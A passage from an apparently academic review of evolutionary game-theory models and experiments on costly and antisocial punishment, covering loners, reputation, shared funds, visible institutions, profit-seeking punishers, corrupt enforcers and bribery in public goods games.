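In Rand and Nowak's 24-strategy game, cooperation fails largely because loners punish cooperators and defectors punish loners. In *Leaving the loners alone*, García and Traulsen (2012) changed one rule so that loners can neither punish nor be punished. A player who joins the game still chooses whether to contribute and whether to punish contributors, defectors, both or neither. These eight combinations, plus staying out, make nine strategies.

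Under this rule, cooperators can spread among loners, and loners among defectors, without being fined. Punishment therefore no longer protects loners and defectors against their usual invaders, but it still protects cooperators, who can fine the defectors that would otherwise replace them. Defectors can also fine cooperators, but they gain little by it because cooperators were no threat to them anyway.

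*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) compares models with four, nine and 24 strategies. When selection is strong, cooperation is as common with nine strategies as with the four in Hauert and colleagues' model, and it collapses only with all 24.

The part of the rule that stops loners from punishing is easier to defend than the part that protects them from punishment. If the public good is a hunt, people who stayed behind can't tell which hunters slacked, so it makes sense that they don't punish. But the hunters know who stayed behind and may live next door to them, so they could punish them. García and Traulsen accept that whether loners can be punished depends on the situation. The rule also can't protect cooperation when joining is compulsory, as it is in most experiments, and it doesn't explain the antisocial punishment in those experiments.

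### Being known as a punisher

In all these models, players know nothing about one another in advance. *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders* (Hilbe and Traulsen, 2012) relaxes this assumption. In its game, a donor can give up c to give a recipient a benefit b. The recipient can then pay a fee γ to fine the donor β. Some recipients fine only defectors, which Hilbe and Traulsen call responsible punishment. Others fine everybody, nobody or only cooperators. With probability λ, the donor knows which kind of recipient it faces before deciding whether to give.

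Some donors always help, some never do, and the rest are opportunists. Opportunists help a recipient they know to be a responsible punisher and refuse any other recipient whose habits they know. When they don't know the recipient's habits, one kind of opportunist helps and the other defects. Combining these four kinds of donor with four kinds of recipient gives 16 strategies.

Suppose that the donors are opportunists who defect when they know nothing. A responsible punisher receives b with probability λ and pays γ with probability 1 − λ, while someone who never punishes receives nothing and pays nothing. In a large population, responsible punishment is therefore profitable when λb is greater than (1 − λ)γ, or

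λ > γ/(γ + b).

In the main example, b is 4 and γ is 1, so donors need to know the recipient's habits just over one time in five. The other kinds of punishers pay their fees and receive nothing extra, because an opportunist has no reason to help someone who fines cooperators or fines everybody.

Hilbe and Traulsen simulated a population of 80. When donors knew nothing about recipients, hardly anybody cooperated. Antisocial punishers could become fairly common by chance, because they had almost no cooperators to fine and so paid almost no fees. Once λ passed the threshold, recipients switched almost immediately to responsible punishment and donors began to cooperate. This happened even when the simulation started with defectors who would fine cooperators. Opportunists who did not punish eventually replaced these defectors by chance, and a responsible punisher does better than anyone else among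 opportunists.

Spite survived only when interactions were largely anonymous, the population was small and the fee for punishing was low. This agrees with the earlier calculations about harming rivals. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 3, the information threshold falls to zero in a population of four, the size at which harming a random rival breaks even. Hilbe and Traulsen point out that anonymity, small groups and low fees are typical of laboratory experiments, which may therefore exaggerate the role of spite in human decisions.

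The result also held when every punished donor retaliated, which made the fee as large as the fine. In Janssen and Bushman's model, retaliation had prevented cooperation from evolving in larger populations. Here a responsible punisher can withstand retaliation because the benefits of reputation make up for the losses. If the fee and the fine are both 3, the formula gives a threshold of three sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

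This remedy works by making punishment selfish, since punishers recover their losses through better treatment later. Strong reciprocators, who would punish even at a lasting loss, do not evolve in the model. The threshold also rises with the number of players in a group, which Hilbe and Traulsen suggest is why most large societies rely on central institutions. The remedy also needs donors who respond to threats, so where unconditional defectors are common, a reputation for punishing brings no benefit until opportunists have spread by chance.

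A 2011 model by dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind had already shown that reputation can help cooperation and punishment evolve together. Hilbe and Traulsen say that its mathematical part did not allow antisocial punishment, and that players could react only to a partner's most recent action. They argue that people will punish responsibly only if doing so earns them a lasting reputation.

### Why trust someone who punishes?

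Donors in Hilbe and Traulsen's model help punishers so that they won't be fined themselves. People may also treat punishers well out of trust, even when they have nothing to fear from them. Ozaki and Ihara (2025) asked how such trust could evolve.

In their first model, people meet in threes: a donor, a recipient and an onlooker. Everyone has a good or bad reputation that the whole population knows. Helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. An onlooker who fines a donor for refusing to help a reputable recipient also earns a good reputation. The three strategies are to never help, to help reputable people, and to help reputable people and punish those who refuse to.

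Let w be the probability that another round follows, α the fee and β the fine. Without punishers, people who help do better than defectors once their share of the population exceeds

(3 − 2w)c/(wb).

For people who help and punish, the threshold is approximately

(3 − 2w)(c + α)/(wb + (α + β)(3 − 2w)).

In one example, w is 0.9, helping costs 10 and gives the recipient 15, and punishing costs 10 and imposes a fine of 20. Helpers who never punish need to make up 89 per cent of the population, while helpers who punish need only about 48 per cent. Punishers have an advantage because they can repair a bad reputation in two ways, and because defectors pay fines as well as losing help. The advantage disappears if the benefit of helping exceeds 40, because losing other people's help is then a strong enough sanction by itself.

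That model assumes that people think well of punishers. In the second model, 100 simulated individuals differ in whether they punish, whether they take punishing into account when they judge others, and how good a reputation they require before they help. Punishing raises a reputation by ten points and helping by one. When both punishing and the tendency to value it could evolve, the population was cooperative in considerably more generations than when nobody valued punishing.

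People who require little of others consider more recipients worth helping, so they help more often and also see more refusals that they think deserve a fine. Punishing therefore becomes an honest signal that someone is helpful, and people who trust punishers tend to direct help to helpful people. The signal is most informative while cooperation is being established, because people's standards differ most then.

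Trust in punishers made cooperation start sooner but did not make it last longer. Punishment seemed to speed the collapse of cooperation, because punishers kept paying to fine people who had failed to help by mistake. The model also rules out antisocial punishment by assumption. Onlookers can fine only donors who refuse to help, and people who never help regard nobody as worth helping, so they never punish. The model therefore explains why people might trust those who punish defectors, but not why punishers would spare cooperators.

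### A moving layer of defectors

Cooperation among fixed neighbours does not require reputations, but antisocial punishment kept it from getting started on the lattice that Rand and three colleagues studied in 2010. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Attila Szolnoki and Matjaž Perc found that prosocial punishment can still support cooperation when some defectors do not punish.

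Their players sit on a square grid and copy neighbours who earn more, with occasional mistakes. Each plays five overlapping public goods games, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. There are four types: cooperators who never punish, cooperators who fine defectors, defectors who never punish, and defectors who fine cooperators. Both kinds of punishment have the same fee and fine. In each game, a punisher pays up to γ, depending on how many of the other four players it fines, and a target loses up to β, depending on how many of them fine it.

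When contributions are multiplied by 3.8, cooperators survive without punishment by forming clusters, and antisocial punishers nearly always die out. When the multiplier is 3, clustering is not enough. If the grid contains only cooperators who punish and defectors who punish, the defectors always win, whatever the fee and fine. Yet when all four types are present, punishing cooperators can take over the whole grid. With a fine of 0.8 and a fee of 0.36, it happens like this:

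1. The four types start out scattered at random. Cooperators have no clusters yet, so both kinds decline rapidly, and those who don't punish die out.
2. Defectors hold nearly the whole grid. Punishing defectors have no cooperators to fine, so they earn the same as other defectors, and by chance each kind slowly comes to occupy its own patches.
3. By luck, a few punishing cooperators survive as a cluster inside a patch of defectors who don't punish. Their fines let the cluster expand.
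4. Near the cluster, punishing defectors have to pay to fine cooperators, while the defectors beside them pay nothing. In a game with two cooperators, the difference is 0.18. Defectors who don't punish therefore take over territory from those who do.
5. The cooperators advance behind them. A thin layer of non-punishing defectors moves outwards and keeps the cooperators away from the defectors who would fine them.
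6. Once the punishing defectors have gone, the cooperators take over the layer as well.

Antisocial punishers thus lose to second-order free riders among the defectors. Cooperators who don't punish don't create the same problem for punishing cooperators, because they cannot survive beside defectors when the multiplier is this low. Szolnoki and Perc tested the mechanism by placing two clusters of punishing cooperators among punishing defectors. The large cluster, which had no protective layer, shrank, while the small one, which had a layer, grew until it filled the grid.

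A higher fee can therefore help cooperation, because it widens the gap between the two kinds of defector. With a fine of 0.52 and a fee of 0.065, the layer advances more slowly, and three types replace one another in an endless cycle. Punishing defectors displace punishing cooperators, who displace the other defectors, who displace the punishing defectors. If the fee is too high relative to the fine, all cooperators die out.

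The remedy requires people to interact with a few stable neighbours, and it fails in a well-mixed population. It also requires a very large population, because a favourable cluster has to form by chance. Even among 640,000 players, the punishing cooperators barely survived the early stage. Szolnoki and Perc conclude that earlier lattice results were misleading because the populations were too small. But human communities have often been much smaller than these grids, so the accidental extinction of punishing cooperators may be the more realistic outcome.

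Their choice of strategies may also matter, because they leave out defectors who fine everybody. According to Wolff, defecting and fining everybody was the only evolutionarily stable strategy in the 2010 lattice model. Such defectors would fine the protective layer as well as the cooperators behind it.

### Paying into a fund

People often punish through a shared institution that members fund in advance, which is called pool punishment. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) models this in groups of nine, where cooperators can pay into a fund that punishes defectors, and defectors can pay into one that punishes cooperators. Each fund multiplies its contributions by ρ. It spends a share α on fining members of its own side who did not pay, and the rest on fining the other side.

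Suppose ρ is 5, α is one half and each payment is 1. If eight cooperators pay, the fund holds 40. A ninth cooperator who doesn't pay saves 1 and loses 20. A single defector also loses 20. This arrangement protects cooperators from both kinds of free rider, but it protects antisocial punishers equally well. If eight defectors pay into their fund, a ninth who doesn't pay loses 20, and so does a lone cooperator.

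The outcome therefore depends on where the population starts. When the multiplier r is below 9, contributors to the public good get back less than they put in, and three kinds of population are stable: defectors who don't punish, defectors who do, and cooperators who do. Salahshour started with equal numbers of all four types. Weak funds died out. Strong funds survived, run by defectors when r was low and by cooperators when it was higher. A higher r helps cooperators because it reduces their net loss from contributing, 1 − r/9. Very small payments into the funds favoured antisocial ones, and very large payments prevented funds altogether.

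In this first model, money in the fund is wasted if there is nobody to fine, while in the second, the fund shares it among those who paid. Funds then survive with a smaller ρ and no longer need to fine members who don't pay. But with ρ = 5, a cooperator in a group with nobody to punish pays 1 and gets 5 back. Paying into the fund is then profitable, so it is unsurprising that people do it. Defectors get the same return from their own fund when they have no cooperators to fine.

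Salahshour presents the models as evidence that altruistic punishment can evolve in a well-mixed population without help from any other mechanism. The result depends partly on the starting population, a quarter of which already consists of punishing cooperators. The first model builds in a solution to the second-order free-rider problem of who will punish the non-punishers, because nobody can support fines on defectors without also supporting fines on members who don't pay. Real tax systems also fine people who don't pay, but they need records and officials to do it.

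### Institutions that people can see

In García and Traulsen's 2019 model of coordinated punishment, players decide how to respond to an institution. In groups of five, each player can support an institution that fines defectors, one that fines cooperators, both or neither. Support costs 0.7, and each supporter adds 1.5 to the fine. Players then decide whether to contribute 1 to a public good. Each contribution is tripled and shared among the other four players. Players can also stay out of the game for a payoff of 1.

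When players can't see which institutions exist before deciding whether to contribute, they have nine strategies. They can stay out, or they can combine one of four choices of support with a choice to contribute or not. In this setting, allowing antisocial institutions lowered cooperation by about six percentage points. Supporters of these institutions never became common, but they provided another way for defection to replace cooperation, because defectors who jointly fine cooperators increase their payoff advantage over them.

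If players can see which institutions exist, they can make their contribution depend on them. They may face neither institution, either one, or both, so there are 16 rules for when to contribute. Combining these with the four choices of which institutions to support, and adding the option of staying out, gives 65 strategies. In García and Traulsen's simulations with all 65, the population nearly always settled into a mixture of two types. Supporters pay for the institution that fines defectors and contribute when it exists. Opportunists pay for no institution and contribute only when one would fine them for defecting.

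If a single supporter is enough to set up the institution, a supporter always earns 3 − 1 − 0.7 = 1.3. An opportunist earns 2 if at least one of the other four players is a supporter and nothing otherwise, so opportunists earn 2(1 − x⁴) on average, where x is their share of the population. The two types earn the same when x⁴ = 0.35, so x is about 77 per cent. The other 23 per cent are supporters, and they set up an institution in 73 per cent of groups, where everybody contributes.

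Opportunists are second-order free riders, but here they do not destroy the institution. If supporters become rarer, opportunists are more often in groups without an institution, where they earn nothing, so supporters then do better. Other types can't invade. Defectors who ignore the institution pay fines, and opportunists exploit players who contribute without an institution. A lone supporter of the antisocial institution earns at most 0.8.

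The rules treat the two institutions alike, but only supporters of the first gain from how opportunists respond, because the first leads opportunists to contribute and the second leads them to stop. This resembles Hilbe and Traulsen's result, in which only people who punish defectors get better treatment in return. García and Traulsen note that individual punishers could support a similar mixture only if they could signal honestly beforehand that they would punish.

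Requiring two supporters instead of one raises the share of supporters to 43 per cent and leaves the proportion of groups with an institution at about 72 per cent. The conclusion is less certain if institutions can be dishonest. García and Traulsen assume that nobody can fake an institution and that every institution works as intended, which leaves out corrupt enforcers.

### Which strategies should a model allow?

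The same game can favour or destroy cooperation depending on which strategies the modeller includes, so researchers disagree about how to choose them. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen propose three principles for this choice.

A model should include every strategy of the same complexity. If a player can condition a fine on someone's contribution, the model should allow fines on contributors as well as on defectors. The four-strategy game with loners does not do this. It has two kinds of cooperator and one kind of defector, so cooperators would be twice as common as defectors even if payoffs made no difference.

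The second principle is to spell out what happens in the interaction being modelled. For example, whether a model should have nine or 24 strategies depends on whether people who stay out can see and reach those who take part. The third principle is to connect the model to well-established observations about behaviour.

García and Traulsen defend the first principle against the objection that it fills models with behaviour nobody shows. They argue that a rare strategy can change the outcome by providing a route from one state to another, as antisocial institutions did in their 2019 model. They also want a model to explain why some behaviour is absent, which it cannot do if the modeller excluded that behaviour.

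This is a strong reason to test a model with more strategies, but it doesn't show which set is correct. The nine-strategy game has four kinds of cooperator, four kinds of defector and one kind of loner. If payoffs made no difference, loners would make up a ninth of the population, compared with a third in Rand and Nowak's game. Even the set of 65 strategies is complete only for players who can see whether an institution exists. Players who could also see how many people supported it would have many more. For games with too many strategies to list, García and Traulsen suggest using learning algorithms from AI research, which can search a wide range of behaviour without the modeller specifying each option.

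The principles can conflict. Wolff left out people who fine cooperators without provocation because Western experiments had not found them. That choice follows the third principle but breaks the first. A model in which antisocial punishment disappears also fits poorly with the third principle, because experiments outside the West have found plenty of it.

The proposed remedies differ a good deal in strength when judged by the first principle. Hilbe and Traulsen report that their results do not change when they include every possible strategy, and the 2019 model was designed to pass this test. Szolnoki and Perc use four strategies, as does Salahshour, although separate choices about whether to contribute and whom to punish would allow at least eight.

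Reputation models have a further difficulty, because people can also vary the norm they use to judge others. García and Traulsen describe a model in which everyone uses the same norm and chooses among four ways of responding to reputations, which produces a great deal of cooperation. When players can also adopt any of 16 norms, cooperation collapses. Players who behave alike earn the same whatever norm they hold, so norms change by chance until they no longer support cooperation. Ozaki and Ihara let people's opinion of punishers evolve but keep the norm for judging helpers fixed.

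### Fining people who help everyone

Every remedy so far is meant to prevent fines on cooperators, but some of these fines may help cooperation, depending on which cooperators are fined. García and Traulsen use a repeated game that shows why. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 3 each, two who defect earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns nothing. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.9. Tit-for-tat players cooperate first and then copy their partner's previous move, while unconditional cooperators always cooperate.

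In a population of tit-for-tat players, a lone defector averages 1.3 per round, because its partners stop cooperating after the first round. Unconditional cooperators earn 3, the same as tit-for-tat players, so they can become more common by chance. A defector earns 4 per round from each unconditional cooperator, so once unconditional cooperators exceed about 63 per cent of the population, a defector does better than anyone else and defection spreads.

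A fine on unconditional cooperators would keep them from reaching that point. This could explain the finding in *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* that conditional cooperators can help sustain cooperation by punishing unconditional ones.

As long as nobody defects, someone who helps everyone can't be told apart from someone who helps only the deserving. Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, describe a population in which defectors never disappear, so the difference stays visible. It contains unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and reciprocators. Reciprocators who have just received help pass it on to the next person they meet. Otherwise they help those with a good reputation and fine those with a bad one.

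Anyone who breaks this rule gets a bad reputation. Unconditional cooperators break it when they help a defector whom a reciprocator would have fined, and they are then fined themselves. Without defectors, unconditional cooperators would keep their good reputation and could spread by chance. Sasaki and Uchida therefore describe defectors as shields that protect reciprocators from unconditional cooperators and from rival strategies such as antisocial punishment.

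Without punishment, the stable share of reciprocators is (b − 2c)/(b − c), or two thirds if helping costs 1 and gives 4. Punishment raises that share, though some defectors remain. The average payoff also rises if the fine is large enough relative to the fee and helping is productive enough. The population reaches this state only if it starts with enough reciprocators; otherwise everyone defects. Everyone must also know everyone else's reputation without error, because a single mistaken report would lead reciprocators to fine one another. The model does not show how much error the system could withstand.

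This argument probably explains little of the antisocial punishment seen in laboratory experiments. Players in a one-shot game see how much someone gave but not whether that person would also have given to defectors. In Rand and Nowak's experiment, the would-be loners who fined high contributors also gave less than others, so they don't look like conditional cooperators guarding against excessive generosity.

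### What people need to observe

The remedies make very different demands on what people know.

| Remedy | What punishers must observe | What possible targets must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Loners neither punish nor pay fines | Who contributed, among those who joined | Nothing |
| Stable neighbours | Which neighbours contributed | Nothing |
| Shared funds | Who contributed and who paid into the fund | Nothing |
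| Visible institutions | Who contributed | Whether an institution exists, before they decide |
| Reputation for punishing defectors | Whether their own partner helped | How their partner treats defectors and cooperators, some of the time |
| Trust in punishers | Whether a donor helped, and the recipient's reputation | The reputation of everyone they might help |
| Fines on unconditional cooperators | Who helped whom, and everyone's reputation | The reputation of everyone they might help, if they are to avoid fines |

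In the first three cases, fines work by changing which types succeed, so targets don't have to know anything in advance. These cases have other restrictions instead: loners must be out of reach, people must keep the same few neighbours, or a fund must automatically fine members who don't pay. In the other four cases, people respond to what they learn about punishers or about one another. These remedies can work among strangers who mix freely if the information reaches them and is usually true.

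Visible institutions require the least information of those four. A player needs one fact about the group instead of a separate fact about each member, so the amount of information needed doesn't grow with group size, whereas Hilbe and Traulsen's threshold does.

None of these remedies could work in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment, where strangers played a compulsory game without learning how anyone had punished before. If one of the remedies explains why participants punished defectors more than cooperators, they must have acquired the habit outside the experiment.

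## What happens when punishers profit from punishing?

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment the fines went back to the experimenter, and in most of the models so far no one receives them. Outside the laboratory, punishers often keep what they take. Roman soldiers brought home trophies, and courts award punitive damages to plaintiffs. Such punishers may be motivated by greed and pay the fee for punishing as an investment.

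A greedy punisher, unlike a spiteful one, punishes only to take the target's money. The selfish punishers described earlier collect nothing from their targets and gain only by weakening rivals. In the public goods game described at the start, a contributor who paid 4 tokens to fine the free rider 12 dropped from 24 tokens to 20, and the free rider dropped from 44 to 32. If the contributor can keep the 12 tokens, both finish with 32, while the contributors who did nothing stay at 24, so punishing now earns more than leaving it to others. But greedy punishers don't want free riders to reform, because they profit from fining them.

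### Taking back a share

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game*, model punishers who recover part of what defectors took from them. Players on a square grid form groups of five. A contribution of 1 grows to r, so each defector gets r/5 from every contributor. An egoistic punisher contributes and then takes back a share β of that r/5 from each defector, paying a fee α. In a group with n contributors (punishers included), P punishers and D defectors, the payoffs are:

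- contributor who doesn't punish: rn/5 − 1
- defector: rn/5 − Pβr/5
- egoistic punisher acting alone: rn/5 − 1 + D(βr/5 − α)
- egoistic punisher paying into a shared fund: rn/5 − 1 + Dβr/5 − α

An individual punisher pays α for each defector, while a member of the fund pays α once, even when there is no one to fine. The altruistic punishers used for comparison pay the same fees but receive nothing.

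Suppose r is 3.5, the fee is 0.3, and a group has two individual punishers, one other contributor and two defectors. Each punisher takes 0.7 from each defector.

| Player | Punishers keep the fines | Fines vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor who doesn't punish | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Defector | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Punisher | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues simulated all fees and shares between 0 and 1, with r set at 2, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. Without punishment, contributors survive on this grid only when r is above about 3.74. When r was 3.5 or more, individual egoistic punishers sustained cooperation at higher fees and lower fines than altruistic punishers could. This advantage disappeared at r = 2, because an egoistic punisher can take at most 0.4 from a defector, while an altruistic one can destroy up to 1. When defectors lost the same amount to either type of punisher, populations with egoistic punishers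 reached full cooperation faster.

With shared funds, egoistic punishment worked over a wider range of fees and fines than altruristic punishment, most clearly when r was low and the fee high, but it rarely led to full cooperation. Members of a fund lose α in every group without defectors, so contributors who don't punish displace them, defectors displace those contributors, and fund members displace the defectors. Raising the fine changed total cooperation very little in this cycle. It mainly replaced punishers with non-punishing contributors, because heavy fines removed the defectors who provided the punishers' income.

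### Is this still costly punishment?

Unlike altruistic punishers, egoistic punishers can invade a population of defectors and resist invasion by contributors who don't punish, as long as the recovered share is worth more than the fee (βr/5 > α). With the figures above, a lone punisher among four defectors loses 0.3 by contributing and gains 1.6 by fining them, so it earns 1.3 while they earn nothing. If a defector appears among punishers, each punisher gains 0.4 by fining it, while a contributor who doesn't punish gains nothing.

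Profitable punishment removes the puzzle of altruistic punishment instead of solving it, because the punisher never makes a sacrifice. Some of Li and colleagues' results do involve a sacrifice. In one simulation r was 2, the fee was 0.5 and β was 1, so a punisher recovered 0.4 from each defector and ended up 0.1 worse off for punishing. Individual punishers still took over the grid, after defectors had eliminated the contributors who didn't punish. The refund there is best seen as a discount on the fee, and the punishers also needed the grid, which kept them apart from these second-order free riders.

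The model also lets only contributors take money, and only from defectors. A defector with the same power would do better than these punishers, because it would keep the net 0.3 that they lose by contributing. If it took money from contributors, it would be robbing them. Li and colleagues leave antisocial punishment to future work, but Rand and Nowak's results make it hard to be confident that the model's punishers would survive it.

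### Enforcers who break the rules

*Power and Corruption*, by Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán (2011), drops the requirement that punishers contribute. Its corrupt enforcers are selfish punishers, like Eldakar and Wilson's, but they also have power, meaning they lose less when punished than ordinary defectors. Úbeda, quoted by Gizmodo, explains that enforcers benefit from a lawful society and that being able to dodge the law compensates them for their work. According to *Egypt Week* (2011), a summary by a biologist who has worked with Úbeda, cooperating civilians and corrupt enforcers coexist when the difference in power is modest, but corrupt enforcers take over the population and cooperation is lost when it is large.

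The payoffs in a follow-up paper, *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012), can limit how common corrupt enforcers become. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator loses 1. A punisher loses 0.2 for each punishment. An ordinary defector loses 6 when punished, and a corrupt enforcer loses q. If q is above 0.8, cooperators and corrupt enforcers do equally well when enforcers make up 2/(q + 1.2) of the population.

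| Corrupt enforcer's loss when punished (q) | Corrupt enforcers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1.8 | 67% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100% | −0.7 |

Everyone would earn 0 if nobody cooperated or punished, so in this example corrupt enforcers leave people better off only if q is above 1.8. The enforcers also need some privilege, because they bear the cost of punishing and ordinary defectors don't. If q rises above 5.8, an ordinary defector does better than a corrupt enforcer and the arrangement breaks down.

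Cooperation can survive large differences in power. In *Hypocrisy and Corruption*, a 2018 paper by Eldakar and others, individuals differ in how easily they can punish and escape punishment. When these differences were large, a powerful selfish minority kept the majority altruistic. The result may differ from that of the corruption game because of how many people can be powerful. In the corruption game, anyone who becomes an enforcer gets the privilege, so too many people become enforcers when the privilege is large.

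### A small payment for honest enforcers

Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán suggested that policymakers might use corruption to society's advantage. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin doubt this, because real societies with more corruption tend to have more crime, less trust and weaker economic development. These correlations don't refute the 2011 model, which also predicts little cooperation where enforcers are very privileged, but they raise the question of whether honest enforcers could sustain cooperation instead.

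In the 2012 model, each non-punisher automatically gives 0.01 to any punisher it meets. This could represent a tax, or the extra status that people often grant to someone who shows anger at injustice. The amount is only a twentieth of what a punisher gives up to punish. But when nobody defects, it leaves cooperators who punish slightly better off than cooperators who don't, so the non-punishers can't spread by chance. With these figures, the punishers keep their advantage until about 5 per cent of the population defects.

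A society of honest punishers, which Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin call righteous, is stable if every defector, enforcer or not, loses more when punished than the 2 it gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating. With the losses in the first row of the table, both the corrupt and the righteous societies are stable, and the average payoff is 1 in the corrupt society and 2 in the righteous one. Which one a population reaches depends on how it starts. Simulations that started with nearly everyone cooperating and nobody punishing ended in defection or corruption, never in righteousness. When nearly everyone started as a corrupt enforcer, up to 80 per cent of simulations ended in righteousness, most often when punishment was harsh and the same for everyone. Punishing corrupt enforcers much more heavily than other defectors led to righteousness less often.

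The payment has to be compulsory, or at least hard to avoid. When Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin added cooperators who never paid, these second-order free riders could spread by chance while there were no defectors, and righteousness then collapsed.

### Hiring the police

Enforcers might instead be specialists who live off the rest of the group. In the model of Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2021), in *Mercenary punishment in structured populations*, players on a grid can contribute, defect or become mercenaries, who don't contribute but watch the group and fine defectors. Contributions of 1 triple, and everyone in the group of five shares them. In a group with x contributors and m mercenaries, the payoffs are:

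- contributor: 3x/5 − 1 − T
- defector: 3x/5 − mβ − T
- mercenary: 3x/5 − G + 5T/m − T

β is the fine, G is the mercenary's expense for keeping watch, and T is a tax that everyone pays, including defectors. Without mercenaries, everyone on this grid ends up defecting.

With no tax and a fine of 0.4, average income is highest when G, the cost of police work, is moderate. When G is very low, everyone becomes a mercenary, and there is nothing to protect because nobody contributes. Contributing loses a player a net 0.4, so police work is the better choice when G is below that. At a somewhat higher G, mercenaries and contributors share the grid without defectors. As G rises further, all three types replace one another in a cycle, and then defectors take over.

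A tax of 0.2 makes defectors less common, but it mostly benefits mercenaries, who now dominate at most values of G and β. If the fine is only 0.1, mercenaries and defectors coexist and contributors disappear, because contributors pay the tax on top of their contribution. A fine of 0.2 can keep contributors in the population, but a small change in G can eliminate them. In one test, contributors and mercenaries took over the grid when G was 0.87, but defectors replaced the contributors when G was 0.88. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki conclude that a tax is justified only when policing is very expensive, and only together with a deterrent fine.

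### When the umpire takes bribes

Mercenaries do punish defectors, but the enforcers in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) may take money to overlook an offence. Two players each pay an umpire a fee of 0.2, then decide whether to give up 0.5 so that the other gains 1. An honest umpire fines a defector 2, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe of 0.2 instead. A player who defects against a cooperator therefore ends up with −1.2 under an honest umpire and 0.6 under a corrupt one, compared with 0.3 each when both cooperate.

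For 0.1, a player can find out in advance which kind of umpire it has and leave the game if it doesn't like the answer. Players copy successful players, and umpires copy successful umpires. The result is a cycle:

1. When umpires are honest, cooperators who don't check do best, because checking wastes 0.1.
2. Honest and corrupt umpires now earn the same. Corrupt ones spread by chance, with help from the occasional defector who looks for an umpire to bribe.
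3. Defectors spread, and cooperation collapses. Only cooperators who check can avoid exploitation, by refusing to play under corrupt umpires.
4. The players settle at one quarter defectors who don't check and three quarters cooperators who do. A corrupt umpire then finds two willing players in only one pair out of 16 and averages 0.05 per pair. An honest one averages 0.4, so honest umpires take over and the cycle restarts.

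Honest umpires can return only if h is less than the square root of f(f + B), where h is the cost of checking, f is the fee and B is the bribe. That limit is about 0.28 here. When new strategies appear very rarely, the long-run ratio of honest to corrupt umpires is (19N + 87) to 109, where N is the number of umpires. With ten umpires, they would be honest about 72 per cent of the time; in a simulation with 50 players the figure was 68 per cent. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the fine. Once a fine is large enough to deter, raising it further doesn't reduce corruption in this model, because corrupt umpires never collect it. In larger populations, or when people try new strategies more often, the swings between honesty and corruption can die down and leave a constant level of corruption.

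The model assumes that the bribe is smaller than the 0.5 a defector saves by not helping. A bribe above 0.5 would deter defection just as a fine does, and the corrupt umpire would resemble Li and colleagues' punishers, who also keep what they take. But players would then cooperate, and the umpire would collect no bribes. A greedy enforcer who can set the bribe will therefore keep it just low enough for defection to continue. Li and colleagues' model fixes the share that punishers recover, so they don't have this choice.

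### Bribery in the laboratory

In real groups, too, powerful enforcers may use their power to attract bribes. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, reports an experiment that he and three colleagues published in 2017. In the experiment, 274 people in Canada played a public goods game in groups of four to seven, with 10 points per round, worth 15 cents each. Each round, the computer picked one member at random as leader, who could use a fixed tax budget to punish the others. In the bribery version, players could also give points to the leader, who then chose whether to accept each player's gift, punish that player or do nothing.

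Contributions fell by 25 per cent, or about 1.4 points per player per round, when bribery was possible, because leaders could gain more from bribes than from contributions. Each contributed point returned 0.3 points to every member in some groups and 0.6 in others. At the lower rate, a leader receives 3.6 points if four players contribute 3 points each, but 12 if they give the leader those points as bribes.

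Giving leaders more power to punish made matters worse. Each tax point spent on punishment removed 1 point from the target in some groups and 3 in others. The odds of accepting a bribe were about twice as high for the stronger leaders. Without bribery, strong leaders had raised contributions in the groups with the lower return. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* reaches a similar conclusion from a model: if people can bribe a central authority, making it stronger harms cooperation, while a weaker authority leaves room for individuals to punish one another.

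Muthukrishna and his colleagues also tried two forms of transparency, in which players could see either how much the leader had contributed or everything the leader did, including the bribes. The table shows how contributions differed from those in the same game without bribery, in standard deviations.

| Return and leader | Bribery | Bribery, leader's contribution visible | Bribery, everything visible |
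|---|---|---|---|
| Low return, weak leader | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Low return, strong leader | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| High return, weak leader | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| High return, strong leader | −0.57 | −0.44 | −0.25 |

Full transparency removed most of the damage in three of the four settings. It had no effect in the fourth, where the return was low and the leader weak. Showing players only the leader's contribution made things slightly worse there, probably because they learned that leaders gave little. These results only partly fit the umpire model, in which information helped because players could leave a corrupt umpire. Here, players had to stay, and a different leader took over at random each round.

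Leaders who had lived in countries with more perceived corruption were more likely to take bribes in the experiment, with odds about 1.2 times as high for each additional standard deviation of exposure. Leaders whose families came from such countries were less likely to do so. Nearly all the players were young people living in Canada, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

### What a fine means when the punisher keeps it

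All the models in this section treat a fine as a price, but people may also take it as a sign that they have done something wrong. If the punisher profits, the same fine can lose that meaning. *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience* (Xiao, 2013) tested this in a sender-receiver game, where one player knows something that another doesn't and sends them a message about it. When people knew that enforcers could make money by punishing, they no longer took punishment as a sign that someone had broken a norm, and punishment had much less influence on behaviour.

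If this holds generally, Li and colleagues' punishers would need larger fines than the model implies to deter people just as much when those people know that the punishers profit. How much larger is unclear, since profit may matter less when everyone can see the offence. In the public goods game, anyone can compare contributions, so a fine on the lowest contributor has an obvious explanation whoever keeps the money.

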